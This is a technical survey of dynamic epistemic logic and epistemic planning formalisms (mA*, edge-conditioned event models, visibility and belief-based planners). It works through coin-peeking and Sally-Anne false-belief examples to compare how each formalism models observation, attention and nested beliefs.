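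This model also handles B in the original story without extra events such as h\*. B believes that C is looking, so his links lead to the events in which C is looking, and he is never left without links. If we treat the opening in the same way, the plan again ends with seven reachable worlds containing the same facts as the seven that mA* produces. The only difference is in C's links from v2 and v3, the two worlds that B considers possible. In mA* these links lead to worlds where the box is closed, but here they lead back to v2 and v3, so B believes that C has seen everything B himself has seen. A's three goals hold in both models, but this result is more sensible because B believes that C is looking at the box.

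The model's size is again exponential in the number of agents. With n agents it has 2ⁿ + 1 events, which is 9 for three agents and 1,025 for ten.

### Links with conditions

Bolander's *Seeing is Believing* (2018) makes much the same diagnosis as Baral and colleagues, but from within DEL. His first formalisation of the Sally-Anne test gives Sally the one-way link to "nothing happens". The result is right when she has left the room. But when Bolander removes the step in which she leaves, the same event model wrongly predicts that she still believes the marble is in the basket, even though she has been in the room the whole time. He traces the mistake to observers being "hardcoded" into the event model, when who sees an action normally depends on the situation.

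His solution is to put conditions on the links. In an edge-conditioned event model, a formula Q(i, e, f) specifies when agent i has a link from event e to event f. The product update changes in one place only. Agent i has a link from (w, e) to (v, f) exactly when i had a link from w to v and

(M, w) ⊨ Q(i, e, f).

The condition is tested in w, the world where the link starts. An ordinary event model is the special case in which every condition is either always true or always false.

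With conditional links, A's peek needs only the original three events:

| Link | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from h to h, and from t to t | always | if looking(B) | if looking(C) |
| from h to t, and from t to h | never | if looking(B) | if looking(C) |
| from h to n, and from t to n | never | if ¬looking(B) | if ¬looking(C) |
| from n to n | always | always | always |

The action type is again a single object that covers all four patterns, and the state in which A performs it determines the token. A can therefore use it without knowing which pattern holds. Each additional bystander adds seven conditional links and no events. The table contains the same information as the two mA* statements about observing a peek, but mA* checks who is looking in the actual world and applies the result to every world, whereas this model checks each world separately.

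Edge conditions can also refer to beliefs, unlike the observability conditions of mA*. For example, a modeller could let C notice the peek if C is looking, or if C believes the box is open and is therefore listening.

Bolander's paper also contains actions that change who observes later actions. He adds a proposition "i sees j" for every pair of agents and defines two general-purpose actions. In the first, an agent changes some facts, and everyone who sees that agent notices. The second changes who sees whom. For example, when Sally leaves, she and Anne stop seeing each other. Each action has two events, whereas Bolander calculates that a standard event model would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1.

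The definition of the second action would have to change slightly for the coin room. As defined, only agents who start or stop seeing someone notice that this has happened. If C stops seeing A, C notices but A does not, so A would not know that her distraction had worked. Bolander mentions an alternative in which everyone who sees C also notices the change, which suits A's distraction better.

At the end of the paper, Bolander describes planning as a next step. Anne could plan to deceive Sally by asking her to go outside and moving the marble while she is away. Baral and colleagues considered this kind of plan impossible in DEL, but Bolander had proposed it a year before the version of their paper that contains the "not possible" sentence.

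### Equal power, unequal size

In *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)*, Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl (2025) work out how edge-conditioned models relate to standard ones. They first extend the definition so that a link can have two conditions. The source condition applies in the world where the link starts, as in Bolander's version, and the target condition applies in the world where it ends. Target conditions let agents learn about themselves. If we add looking(B) as a target condition to B's links between h and t, then when B sees the peek, he also learns that he was looking. In the coin room he already knew that, but target conditions matter for people who are wrong about what they pay attention to, the case that interests Belardinelli and colleagues.

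They also give rules for calculating what holds after an action from what held before. Let [e]ψ mean that ψ is true after event e. For the peek in the table, their rule for belief gives the following when the coin is heads up and A is able to peek:

- If C is looking, then C believes ψ after the peek exactly if C believed both [h]ψ and [t]ψ before it.
- If C is not looking, then C believes ψ after the peek exactly if C believed [n]ψ before it, and [n]ψ is equivalent to ψ.

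Which of these two cases applies depends only on looking(C), the fluent that the distraction changes.

Standard and edge-conditioned event models are equally expressive. We can easily turn a standard model into an edge-conditioned one by giving each link a condition that is always true. This makes the model at most three times as large by Belardinelli and colleagues' measure, which counts events, links and the symbols in all formulas.

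To convert in the other direction, we collect the conditions on all links into or out of an event and make one copy of the event for each consistent assignment of truth values to them. We add each copy's assignment to its precondition. We link one copy to another if the original link's source condition is true under the first copy's assignment and its target condition is true under the second's. For the three-event peek, the conditions at h are whether B is looking and whether C is looking, so h splits into four events. So does t, while n has no conditions and remains a single event. The result is the nine-event model we built by hand.

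Splitting events can make a model exponentially larger, and Belardinelli and colleagues prove that this is sometimes unavoidable. Their example is an event that reveals a fact p to whoever is paying attention. Its edge-conditioned model has two events, one that reveals p and one in which nothing happens, and a total size of at most 4 + 11n for n agents. Any standard event model with the same effect in every state has at least 2ⁿ events.

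The proof uses a small test state for each set G of agents, with two worlds, w₁ and w₂. In w₁, the actual world, p is true and exactly the agents in G are paying attention. In w₂, p is false. Every agent has a single link, from w₁ to w₂. After the event, the agents outside G must still have a link to a world where p is false, because they noticed nothing, while the agents in G must not have one. All agents have the same link in the test state, so in a standard event model the difference between them can come only from the links of the designated event. Each set G requires different links, and so a different designated event. With n agents there are 2ⁿ such sets, so there are at least 2ⁿ designated events.

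The same argument applies to the coin. Suppose that in w₁ the coin is heads up, the box is open and G is the set of bystanders who are looking, while in w₂ the box is closed, so nobody can peek there. After the peek, exactly the bystanders outside G must have a link to w₂. The n − 1 bystanders give 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets G, and each needs its own designated event. Any list of standard event models for a peek therefore needs exponentially many designated events, whether they are in one large model or spread over many copies.

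Belardinelli and colleagues also compare their models with generalized arrow updates, which Barteld Kooi and Bryan Renne introduced in 2011. Arrow updates have source and target conditions on their links but no preconditions, so DEL had state-dependent links well before 2018. They are as expressive as standard event models but larger for some actions. Edge-conditioned models are at most a constant factor larger than either. Arrow updates also lack postconditions, as Bolander points out, so they could describe A's peek but not the distraction before it.

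### Counting events in logics of attention

The growth is easiest to see in logics of attention, where researchers encountered it before they had edge-conditioned models. Bolander credits Hans van Ditmarsch and colleagues with introducing a proposition for "agent i is paying attention" into DEL in 2013. In a 2016 model by Bolander and colleagues, agents pay attention either to everything or to nothing. The model has one event for each combination of a true or false announcement and a set of attentive agents, plus one event in which nothing happens. This gives 2ᵐ⁺¹ + 1 events for m agents, or 9 for two agents and 2,049 for ten. What an agent learns in this model depends on a fluent in the state, so the remark that DEL research had not explored the link between the state and observability was already out of date when Baral and colleagues repeated it in 2019.

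Belardinelli and Bolander (2023), in *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents*, model agents who can attend to some facts and not to others. In their example, a well-known psychological experiment, Ann watches a video and counts basketball passes while a person in a gorilla costume walks through the scene. The video reveals that there are 15 passes and that there is a gorilla. Ann attends only to the passes, so afterwards she believes that there were 15 and has no opinion about whether there was a gorilla.

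Literals are facts and negated facts. In the standard event model for revealing n literals to m agents, each event either omits a given literal or includes it and specifies which of the m agents are attending to it. There are 2ᵐ possible combinations of attending agents, so each literal has 1 + 2ᵐ options and the model has (1 + 2ᵐ)ⁿ events. For the video with Ann and one other viewer, this gives 5² = 25 events.

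In Belardinelli and colleagues' edge-conditioned version, an event specifies only which literals are revealed, so there are 2ⁿ events regardless of the number of agents. The conditions on the links represent attention. For example, one of Ann's links leads from the event that reveals both facts to the event that reveals only the passes. Its source condition is that she attends to the passes and not to the gorilla, and its target condition is that she attends to the passes. Each literal is either not revealed, revealed but missed by the agent, or revealed and taken in, so each agent has 3ⁿ conditional links.

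| Agents | Literals | Events in the standard model | Events in the edge-conditioned model | Conditional links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 2 | 1,089 | 4 | 45 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,050,625 | 4 | 90 |
| 2 | 5 | 3,125 | 32 | 486 |

Adding agents no longer enlarges the event model much, but the last row shows that the model still grows exponentially with the number of literals, because each set of revealed literals remains a separate event. Belardinelli and Bolander had offered a different remedy in 2023. Instead of listing the events and links, they describe them with formulas, such as a rule that an agent who attends to a fact learns it. The length of this description grows only linearly with the number of agents and the number of facts. As with mA*, a program can work out a large event model from the compact description.

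The 2023 and 2025 models do not include distractions. In them, revealing something changes agents' beliefs but not their attention. A planner that manipulates attention needs postconditions as well. Belardinelli and colleagues consider these trivial to add to edge-conditioned models, and Bolander's version already had them.

### Which version of the claim survives

Only the milder claim holds, and only for standard event models whose events the modeller lists one by one. To cover a peek in front of n − 1 bystanders, the list must contain at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ designated events, whereas mA* needs one "observes" statement for the peeker and one "aware_of" statement for each bystander. Three agents require at least 4 designated events, which is inconvenient, but twenty require at least 524,288, which is prohibitive. Edge-conditioned event models, which also belong to DEL, describe the same peek with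 three events, so the problem is not a limit of DEL in general.

Baral and colleagues themselves regard mA* as less expressive than event models and call its simplicity a design choice. They give an example of an event model that mA* cannot reproduce, a peek during which A believes that B is also looking into the box while B notices nothing.

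## Agents who are wrong about who is watching

In that last example, A is wrong about who is watching. The coin plan leads B to make a similar mistake. Only A and C observe the distraction, a rule that *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA* (Son 2024) keeps. B therefore still believes that C is looking at the box. This causes no problem until A opens the box, when the original semantics of mA* gives B inconsistent beliefs about C.

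Suppose everyone is looking at the start and the coin is heads up. After the distraction there are four worlds:

| World | Coin | C | A's links lead to | B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1, the actual world | heads | looking away | d1, d2 | d3, d4 | d1, d2 |
| d2 | tails | looking away | d1, d2 | d3, d4 | d1, d2 |
| d3 | heads | looking | d3, d4 | d3, d4 | d3, d4 |
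| d4 | tails | looking | d3, d4 | d3, d4 | d3, d4 |

Now A opens the box.

1. mA* checks the observability conditions in the actual world, d1. B is looking there and C is not, so A and B are full observers and C is oblivious.
2. In the event model, A and B therefore have loops at e, the event in which the box opens. C's only link from e leads to n, in which nothing happens.
3. B's links from the new actual world, (d1, e), lead to (d3, e) and (d4, e). The box is open in both, and C is looking at it.
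4. C has links from d3 to d3 and d4, and from e to n. C's links from (d3, e) therefore lead to (d3, n) and (d4, n), where the box is closed. C's links from (d4, e) lead to the same two worlds.

B now believes that C is looking at an open box but that C thinks it is closed. The problem comes from step 2, where C is oblivious in d1, but the event model also makes C oblivious in d3 and d4, where C is looking. The same problem occurs at the peek, where B believes that C was watching the peek but missed it.

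### Working out the observers in every world

Buckingham and colleagues repair this by evaluating the observability statements in every world of the current state. Each world u then has its own full observers F(u), partial observers P(u) and oblivious agents O(u). A formula Ω(u) describes this pattern. It requires that every full observer meets one of its "observes" conditions, every partial observer meets one of its "aware_of" conditions, and no oblivious agent meets any condition. (The printed formula joins an oblivious agent's negated conditions with "or". It has to be "and" when an agent has more than one.)

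The event model for a world-altering action contains one event for each pattern that occurs somewhere in the state, plus n. Each of these events has the action's usual effects, and its precondition is the executability condition together with Ω(u). In the coin room, B is looking in all four worlds and C is looking in two of them, so opening the box needs three events:

| Event | Precondition | A's and B's links lead to | C's links lead to |
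|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | A has the key, B is looking, C is not | e1, e2 | n |
| e2 | A has the key, B and C are looking | e1, e2 | e1, e2 |
| n | none | n | n |

If an agent is a full observer under an event's pattern, it has links from that event to all events in which the action happens. An oblivious agent has a link only to n. The designated event, here e1, is the one that matches the actual world.

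Sensing actions and announcements have two events per pattern, one where the formula is true and one where it is false. Full observers have links only between events that agree on the formula, while partial observers also have links between events that disagree on it.

When A opens the box, B's links from (d1, e1) lead to (d3, e2) and (d4, e2). C is a full observer in d3 and d4, so C's links from there lead back to the same two worlds, where the box is open. B now believes that C saw the box open, as B should, since B thinks C is looking.

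The peek works the same way, with five events. The plan still ends with twelve worlds, seven of them reachable, and they contain the same facts as before. Only C's links from the two worlds that B considers possible have changed:

| After the plan | Original mA* | Observers worked out in every world |
|---|---|---|
| A knows which side is up | yes | yes |
| B believes that A knows | yes | yes |
| C believes that A does not know | yes | yes |
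| B believes that C is looking | yes | yes |
| B believes that C believes the box is open | no | yes |
| B believes that C believes A knows | no | yes |

A is aware of B's mistake. She knows that C looked away and that B did not notice, so she believes that B believes C saw everything.

The new event models stay small as long as few patterns occur, but at worst every world has its own pattern. If twenty agents are in the room and C is the only one to look away, and only A notices, there are two patterns and the peek again needs five events. This approach avoids a fixed list of standard event models, which would have to cover every possible pattern, but the planner has to build a new event model for each state it visits.

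### What B's mistake does to A's goals

A's original three goals hold under both semantics, so a planner that only ever receives those goals would never reveal the fault. But suppose A also wants B to keep quiet about the peek. If B thinks C saw it anyway, he has no reason not to mention it to C. A would then add the goal that B believes C to be ignorant:

Bel(B, ¬Bel(C, Kw(A, heads))).

Distracting C, opening the box and peeking achieves this goal under the original semantics, so a planner would return that plan, but the plan fails under the repaired semantics.

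The fault can also make a planner miss plans that work. In Pham and colleagues' example, C has already looked away without B noticing, and A wants B to believe that C knows about A's peek. A only has to open the box and peek, since B already thinks that C is watching. Under the original semantics, this plan fails because B ends up believing that C still thinks the box is closed.

To achieve the goal about C's ignorance, the modeller can let B observe the distraction by adding "B observes distract(C)⟨A⟩ if looking(B)". B's links after the distraction then lead to d1 and d2, where C is looking away. In both worlds, C is oblivious when A opens the box and when she peeks, so B correctly believes that C has missed everything. Both semantics now produce the same four reachable worlds, and all four goals hold. The added statement is justified only if B can see what happens to C in the room being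 modelled.

All four goals can also be achieved without changing the rules. B distracts C, so B knows that C is looking away, and then A opens the box and peeks. But A doesn't notice the distraction, so she believes that C is watching and ends up thinking that C has found her out. Only C and the agent who distracts C notice a distraction, so either A or B always misses it. If A cares what she herself will believe about C, the goal has to include that too.

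### The same repair with conditions on the links

Pham and colleagues had already fixed this fault with edge-conditioned event models, in which a link holds for an agent only where stated conditions are true. They take these conditions directly from the "observes" and "aware_of" statements. The model has two events for a world-altering action and three for a sensing action or announcement, regardless of the number of agents. The planner can build the model once, in advance, without information about the state in which the action will occur.

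They prove that an observer's beliefs about another agent's beliefs now depend on whether the observer thinks that agent is watching. If B believes that C is watching and that C believes the condition for an effect is true, then B will believe that C believes the effect holds. If B believes that C is not watching, B's beliefs about C's beliefs do not change. The original semantics does not guarantee either result.

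Buckingham and colleagues write that this earlier semantics appears to handle second-order false beliefs (false beliefs about what another agent believes), but that nobody had presented a formal proof. The two repairs give the same result. Suppose A can open the box in world w. In the edge-conditioned version, w combines with the single opening event e. In the other version, w combines with the one opening event for its own pattern. We can match these two pairs for every such w, and match the pairs with n as well. In both versions, an agent who observes the opening in w has links to the worlds it considered possible before, now with the box open. An oblivious agent has links to unchanged copies of the worlds it considered possible before. The links therefore match too, and the same argument works for sensing and announcements.

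The choice between them is practical. Edge conditions make the event models smaller and reusable, but the planner needs a different product update. The 2024 version keeps the ordinary product update, so a planner that already uses mA* only has to replace the routine that builds its event models.

### Sally at the keyhole and a tapped telephone

B believes that C saw more than C did, whereas in the usual examples of second-order false belief, someone has seen more than another agent realises. Buckingham and colleagues take one such example from a 2016 paper by Braüner, Blackburn and Polyanskaya. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, but secretly watches from outside as Anne moves it to a box. Anne expects Sally to look in the basket when she comes back, although Sally knows that the marble is in the box.

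In mA*, moving the marble makes "the marble is in the basket" false. Anne always observes the move, and Sally observes it if she is watching. Before the move there are two possible worlds. Sally is watching in the actual world, but Anne considers only the other world possible, where Sally is not watching. The original semantics uses the actual world to determine who observes the move, so it treats Sally as a full observer in both worlds. Anne then believes that Sally believes the marble is in the box, even though Anne thinks Sally was not watching. A child who reasoned this way would fail the Sally-Anne false-belief test.

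With the observers worked out in every world, there are two patterns and three events. Three reachable worlds remain after the move:

| World | Marble | Sally | Sally's links lead to | Anne's links lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1, the actual world | box | watching | m1 | m2 |
| m2 | box | not watching | m3 | m2 |
| m3 | basket | not watching | m3 | m3 |

At m1 the marble is in the box, and Sally's link loops back to m1, so she knows where the marble is. Anne's link from m1 leads to m2, where the marble is also in the box, but Sally's link from m2 leads to m3, where it is in the basket. Anne therefore believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. Sally knows that Anne believes this, because Sally's loop at m1 followed by the same two links also leads to m3.

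In the second story, A and B are sitting in the same room, and neither knows whether some fact p is true. A takes a phone call in which an outsider tells her that p is true. She assumes that B pays no attention to her affairs, but B has tapped her phone. The modeller writes that the conversation announces p, that A observes it, and that B observes it if the phone is tapped. Four worlds cover the combinations of whether p is true and whether the phone is tapped. A considers only the two worlds without a tap possible, while B considers only the two with a tap possible.

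After the call, both know that p is true. A's only link leads to a world without a tap, where B missed the conversation and cannot tell whether p is true. So A believes that B does not know. Anne's belief was slightly different, because she thought Sally was wrong about the marble rather than merely uncertain.

A and B are both full observers of the call, but they have no common belief in p because A believes that B has not heard the call. In the original mA*, common belief among the full observers was a theorem. That theorem no longer holds, because it depended on the assumption that full observers know who else is observing.

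### Who sees whom

Bolander had already made second-order false beliefs possible in 2018 with his "i sees j" propositions. These can be true in some worlds and false in others, so agents can be wrong about who sees whom. For example, a state can represent that John sees Mary while Mary believes he does not. States also include "i sees i", which is normally true in every world. Making it false would describe an agent who does not notice its own actions, which Bolander calls a "drunk agent".

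His main example is a test involving a chocolate bar. John puts the chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room. He then peeks in through the window without Mary seeing him, and she moves the chocolate to a box. Each step becomes one action:

- John makes "the chocolate is in the drawer" true.
- John and Mary stop seeing each other.
- John starts seeing Mary. Only he notices this.
- Mary makes "in the drawer" false and "in the box" true.

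The result is the same three-world model as for Sally and Anne, with John replacing Sally, Mary replacing Anne and the drawer replacing the basket.

Bolander proves that no standard event model with two events can turn the state before Mary's move into one with this second-order false belief, as long as everyone's beliefs stay consistent. One event has to move the chocolate and the other leave it alone. John sees the move, so he needs a loop at the first event. But Mary has to believe he missed it, so he also needs a link from the first event to the second. Since links in a standard event model do not depend on the world, John would have both links in the world Mary considers possible. She would then think he was unsure where the chocolate was, when she should think he was sure it was in the drawer.

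Three events are enough to model Anne's move, but Bolander objects that such a model already contains the structure of the final state, so whoever draws it has to solve the puzzle first. The event model that Buckingham and colleagues generate also has three events, but the modeller writes only that Sally observes the move if she is watching, and a program works out the rest.

Seeing C is also a more precise condition than looking at the box, since B can look at the box without seeing C. Bolander mentions an alternative in which everyone who sees C notices when C looks away. Under that assumption, B is wrong about C only when he does not see C. A modeller can express this in mA* by adding a perspective fluent sees(B, C) and writing "B observes distract(C)⟨A⟩ if sees(B, C)".

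Bolander also defines an action that establishes joint attention by making everyone in a group see everyone else. Afterwards, whatever a member does becomes common belief in the group. The action is therefore a reference-setting action for later actions by any member, and a planner could use it to prevent members from being wrong about one another.

### Robustness and faithfulness

Bolander proposes two criteria for judging how well a formalism handles such stories. It is robust if it can handle as many false-belief tasks as possible, with no strict limit on the depth of beliefs about beliefs. It is faithful if each action in the story corresponds naturally to a formal action, without requiring ingenuity from the modeller, and if the formalisation contains nothing else. His ultimate aim is an artificial agent that can hear a story in plain language and formalise it by itself.

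The original mA* does quite well on faithfulness, because a modeller describes an action without anticipating its outcome. But it fails on robustness whenever one observer is wrong about another.

Bolander claims that his formalism is robust but leaves a formal proof for later. He says it cannot handle three well-known tasks, about an ice cream, a birthday puppy and a clown in a park, because they involve untruthful announcements. He is also cautious about faithfulness, since a person still has to turn "John leaves the room" into a statement about who stops seeing whom.

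Buckingham and colleagues argue that their semantics is robust because it works with any mA* domain. This shows that the semantics is not tailored to one example, but it doesn't show that mA* can express many of the tasks. Announcements in mA* are always truthful, so it cannot express the same three tasks. Their theorems also go no deeper than beliefs about beliefs.

The construction itself can handle deeper levels of belief. Suppose Anne has spotted Sally at the keyhole, and Sally has not realised it. The state before the move needs one more world. Three events are enough, because there are still only two patterns, Sally watching and Sally not watching. After the move, Sally wrongly believes that Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. The state represents the extra level of belief, and the description of the move stays the same.

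Their version of Sally and Anne is less faithful than Bolander's in one respect. It starts with Sally already outside and Anne already wrong about her, so the modeller has to write Anne's mistaken belief into the initial state. mA* could produce that belief with two more actions. Leaving would make "Sally is watching" false with both observing, and going to the keyhole would make it true with only Sally observing. In the coin plan, B's mistake already comes from an action.

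Buckingham and colleagues add that DER, an action language that Rajaratnam and Thielscher published in 2021, fails the same test for much the same reason as the original mA*.

### Agents who suspect that something happened

In the work described so far, an agent who misses an action is sure that nothing happened, but people who leave a room are often less sure. Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023) extend mA* to cover this uncertainty in *Reasoning about Non-Deterministic Observability and Hypothetical Action Occurrences in Multi-Agent Domains*, using a textbook story about two stockbrokers as an example.

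Anne and Bill are sitting in a Wall Street bar when a messenger brings Anne a letter about the company United Agents. Neither of them knows how the company is doing. Anne could read the letter while Bill is away getting a drink at the bar, but she does not.

The extension has two new kinds of statement. "May_observe" is for an agent who is unsure whether the action happens but would learn its result if it did. "May_aware_of" is for an agent who is equally unsure and would not learn the result. Bill is aware of Anne's reading if he is at the table, and may be aware of it if he is not. The event model has the usual three events: Anne reads good news, Anne reads bad news, or nothing happens. From each of them Bill has links to all three. (In the printed definition, the links from "nothing happens" to the two reading events require both new conditions at once, although these exclude each other.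 The example works only if either one is enough.)

Anne leaves the letter alone, so the designated event is the one in which nothing happens, but Bill's beliefs still change. Before he went to the bar, he believed that Anne did not know how the company was doing. When he comes back, he no longer believes this, though he does not believe that she knows either. If he had been oblivious, he would have kept his old belief.

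In a second version, each leaves the table once and reads the letter while the other is away. Both then know how the company is doing, but neither knows whether the other knows.

This affects the coin plan if C is the suspicious type and is possibly aware of A's peek whenever C is not looking. Suppose A opens the box in front of everyone, distracts C and then peeks. C knows the box is open and considers it possible that A has looked inside. A's original goal still holds, because C is not convinced that A knows which side is up. But the plan does not achieve the stronger goal of making C believe that A does not know.

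If A distracts C before opening the box, the stronger goal holds as well. C believes that the box is closed, so a peek is impossible in every world C considers. With an unsuspecting C the two orders were equally good. (A modeller who makes C suspicious of the opening too would take this advantage away again.)

### Whether belief keeps its usual properties

Buckingham and colleagues leave aside untruthful announcements and leave open how other extensions of mA*, such as those for correcting false beliefs, would work under their semantics. They are also unsure whether states keep the KD45 properties, which require that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that the agent is aware of what it believes and does not believe. The definition of the links is enough to answer much of this question.

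B's beliefs can still become inconsistent in the plan where A opens the box before she signals to him. He still believes the box is closed, so the peek leaves him with no links. Working out the observers in every world does not prevent this, because B is wrong about the box, not about who is watching. In general, an observer's beliefs become inconsistent exactly when the observer had ruled out what it now sees.

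Son describes the same failure for an agent who is wrongly convinced of which side of the coin is up and then looks at it. Son proposes a product update that can add the missing links. Bolander had suggested using plausibility models to revise false beliefs. These models rank worlds by how likely an agent thinks they are, so the agent can fall back on a world it had considered unlikely. Bolander and Grosinger use them in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models* for a robot that decides which of a person's false beliefs are worth correcting. In 2026, Thielscher and Son examined postulates for belief revision in models with several agents.

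Agents remain aware of their own beliefs if each agent is right about whether it is observing. C meets this condition in the coin room because it always notices when it is distracted or signalled to. C then has the same kind of link in every world it considers possible as in the actual world, so the new state keeps the required pattern.

Under the formal definition, an agent who is wrong about whether it is looking can also become wrong about its own beliefs. Suppose C has started looking at the box without realising it, and A opens the box. C's links then lead to worlds where the box is open and C is not looking. C's links from those worlds lead to worlds where the box is closed. C therefore believes that the box is open, and also believes that C believes it is closed.

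Before the definition, Buckingham and colleagues give an informal explanation with a different rule, under which C has a link between two opening events only if C is a full observer in both. If C observes the opening in one world and is oblivious in another, C also has a link from the first world's opening event to "nothing happens". In this case C's links would lead only to worlds where the box is closed, so C would watch the box open and still believe that it is shut. An agent who is merely unsure whether it is looking would be left unsure whether anything had happened, whereas under the formal definition it learns that the box is open but remains unsure whether it was looking.

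With target conditions as Belardinelli and colleagues use them, the unsure agent would learn both that the box is open and that it was looking, but an agent convinced that it is not looking would have no links left. In their running example, a researcher called Ann makes the opposite mistake. She believes she reads every part of a job applicant's CV attentively, but she attends to the publications and overlooks the contributions to diversity. Her beliefs stay consistent because she thinks the CV did not mention diversity. A modeller who wants to exclude both kinds of mistake can use Belardinelli and colleagues' principle of attention introspection, which requires that an agent attends to the same things in every world it considers possible.

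## Other planning formalisms and what they allow a planner to manipulate

In mA\*, the fluent looking(C) helps determine what C notices, and a planner can find the distraction because an action can make that fluent false. Other planning formalisms represent observation differently, and some contain nothing that A could change. *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision* (Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin, 2024) sorts several formalisms by what an agent observes. An agent observes an action in mA\*, another agent in Bolander's "i sees j" formalism, and a fact in the paper's own formalism.

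This choice affects whether an action can change who observes what, and whether an agent can be wrong about who is observing. Many of these formalisms also exclude some kinds of belief, often so that an ordinary classical planner can do the search.

### Storing what each agent sees

Cooper, Herzig and colleagues (2016), in *A Simple Account of Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning*, do without an explicit set of possible worlds. A state is a list of true facts, and some of these have the form S(i, p), "agent i sees whether p". Such visibility facts can be nested, so S(C, S(A, heads)) means that C sees whether A sees which side of the coin is up. Knowledge follows from what is on the list:

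- Agent i knows p exactly if S(i, p) and p are both true.
- Agent i knows ¬p exactly if S(i, p) is true and p is false.

Actions add and delete visibility facts in the same way as other facts, so Cooper and colleagues can translate a problem into PDDL, the standard input language of classical planners, and give it to an existing planner.

One of their examples resembles the coin story. A student wants to read an exam in her teacher's office without the teacher knowing, and to end up outside. While the teacher is in the office, she sees whether the student knows the exam topic, and when she leaves, that visibility fact is deleted. If the teacher can leave the door open, the student can go in with her, wait until she leaves, read the exam and walk out. The planner found a shorter plan, in which the teacher opens the door but never goes in. Because the planner chooses the teacher's actions as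 well as the student's, a plan shows that the exam is unsafe, but not that the student can read it through her own actions alone.

If the teacher always closes the door when she leaves, there is no plan. Cooper and colleagues explain that the door is open only while the teacher is inside. Their rules do let the student stay behind and read the exam in the closed office, but the student then cannot get out until the teacher returns. When she does, she sees at once that the student knows the topic, because an agent that gains a visibility fact learns how things stand now, including changes it missed.

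For the coin, suppose that the box is open and everyone is looking. A does not yet see which side is up, and B and C both see that she does not. The two actions are:

- distract(C) deletes S(C, S(A, heads)).
- peek adds S(A, heads).

After both actions, A knows which side is up and B knows that she knows, but C does not. Without the distraction, C would know too. The nested visibility fact serves the same purpose as looking(C).

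However, the two actions lead to the same list of facts in either order, so a planner would also accept a plan in which A peeks in front of C and then distracts C, as if C forgot the peek on looking away. Cooper and colleagues prevent this in the exam problem by adding a precondition that the teacher cannot leave while the student knows the exam topic. They call this design counterintuitive and attribute it to the use of knowledge instead of belief. In the coin room, the same fix would forbid anyone to distract C once A has looked at the coin.

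Since knowledge is always true, C can become unsure what A knows but cannot be wrong about it. The stronger goal, that C believes A does not know, therefore cannot be achieved. B cannot be wrong about C either. B notices the distraction by default, because a visibility fact stays true until an action deletes it. For B to miss the distraction, the distracting action must also delete S(B, S(C, S(A, heads))), which leaves B unsure whether C is watching. In mA\*, B does not notice the distraction by default.

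The logic also requires anyone who knows "p or q" to know p or know q. With two coins, A could not learn that at least one shows heads without learning that a particular coin does. The logic can still express B's part of the goal. *A Lightweight Epistemic Logic and its Application to Planning*, a later paper from the same line of work, points out that visibility facts can express "I don't know whether p, but I know that you know whether p", which is B's position after the peek. Chains of "knows that" in front of a single fact cannot express this.

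A planner can also compute what agents see instead of storing it. *What you get is what you see* (2019), by Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, extends the idea of seeing a proposition to variables such as an object's location. An agent sees whether one object is farther away than another if it sees all the variables in that comparison. In the coin room, a modeller could write one rule that an agent sees the coin if the box is open and the agent is bending over it, and another that C sees what A is doing if C is facing her. The distraction then only has to turn C around, and the planner uses the rules to compute what C sees.

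If such rules use only the current state, the order of the actions again makes no difference. Whether C turns away before or after A looks, the result is an open box with A bending over it and C facing away. A would also stop knowing which side of the coin is up as soon as she closed the box. An agent could not know that two coins match without seeing both, because seeing a comparison requires seeing everything in it.

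In *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022), each agent controls certain facts, which it always sees, and can switch another agent's view of them on or off. This is more like changing who can open one's files than like distracting someone. If "A has looked into the box" were a fact under A's control, she could hide it from C before looking, but she could not hide a fact that B controls.

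### Storing what each agent believes

Engesser and colleagues keep the idea of a state as a list of facts but give agents a memory. Their language, REDA, has two belief facts for each agent i and fact p. One says that i has a true belief about p, meaning that i is right about whether p holds. The other says that i has a "mere belief" about p, meaning a belief that is not knowledge. Together they distinguish four cases:

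| True belief about p | Mere belief about p | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | i observes p |
| yes | yes | i does not observe p but happens to be right |
| no | yes | i has a false belief |
| no | no | i has no belief about p |

An agent that stops observing a fact keeps its last belief about it as a mere belief. If the fact changes later, a correct mere belief becomes false and a false one becomes correct. Agents can also start and stop observing one another's beliefs, which gives the following version of the coin plan:

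1. At the start, A has no belief about which side is up. B and C both observe that she has none.
2. A distracts C, who stops observing what A believes about the coin. C's belief that A has no idea is now a mere belief, though still correct.
3. A peeks, which means that she starts observing which side is up. C's belief about her becomes false. B is still observing her, so he knows that she knows.

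The stronger version of A's goal also holds, because C believes that A does not know. If A peeks first and distracts C afterwards, C still correctly believes that A knows, so the planner rejects the plan without needing an extra precondition.

Agents in REDA can also be wrong about who is observing. Suppose B stops observing whether C observes the lid, C then stops observing the lid, and A opens the box. C still believes that the box is closed, while B believes that C knows it is open. The original mA\* gave the wrong result in this case.

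REDA allows nested beliefs only up to depth two. C's belief about A's knowledge of the coin already uses both levels, so REDA cannot express the further goal that B should believe that C is unaware of A's knowledge.

Engesser and colleagues acknowledge another restriction. B cannot see that C has turned away while remaining unsure what C believes about the lid. To observe that C is not observing the lid, B has to observe both of C's belief facts about it, so B also knows whether C's belief is right, wrong or absent.

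REDA's actions are also narrower than everyday distractions. Each time an agent stops observing something, it counts as a separate action, so Sally's departure in the Sally-Anne task takes one action for Sally to stop observing the marble and another for Anne to stop observing Sally. Distracting C from both the lid and A would likewise take at least two actions. Unless the modeller adds preconditions that tie them together, a planner can use one without the other and leave C watching the lid but not A.

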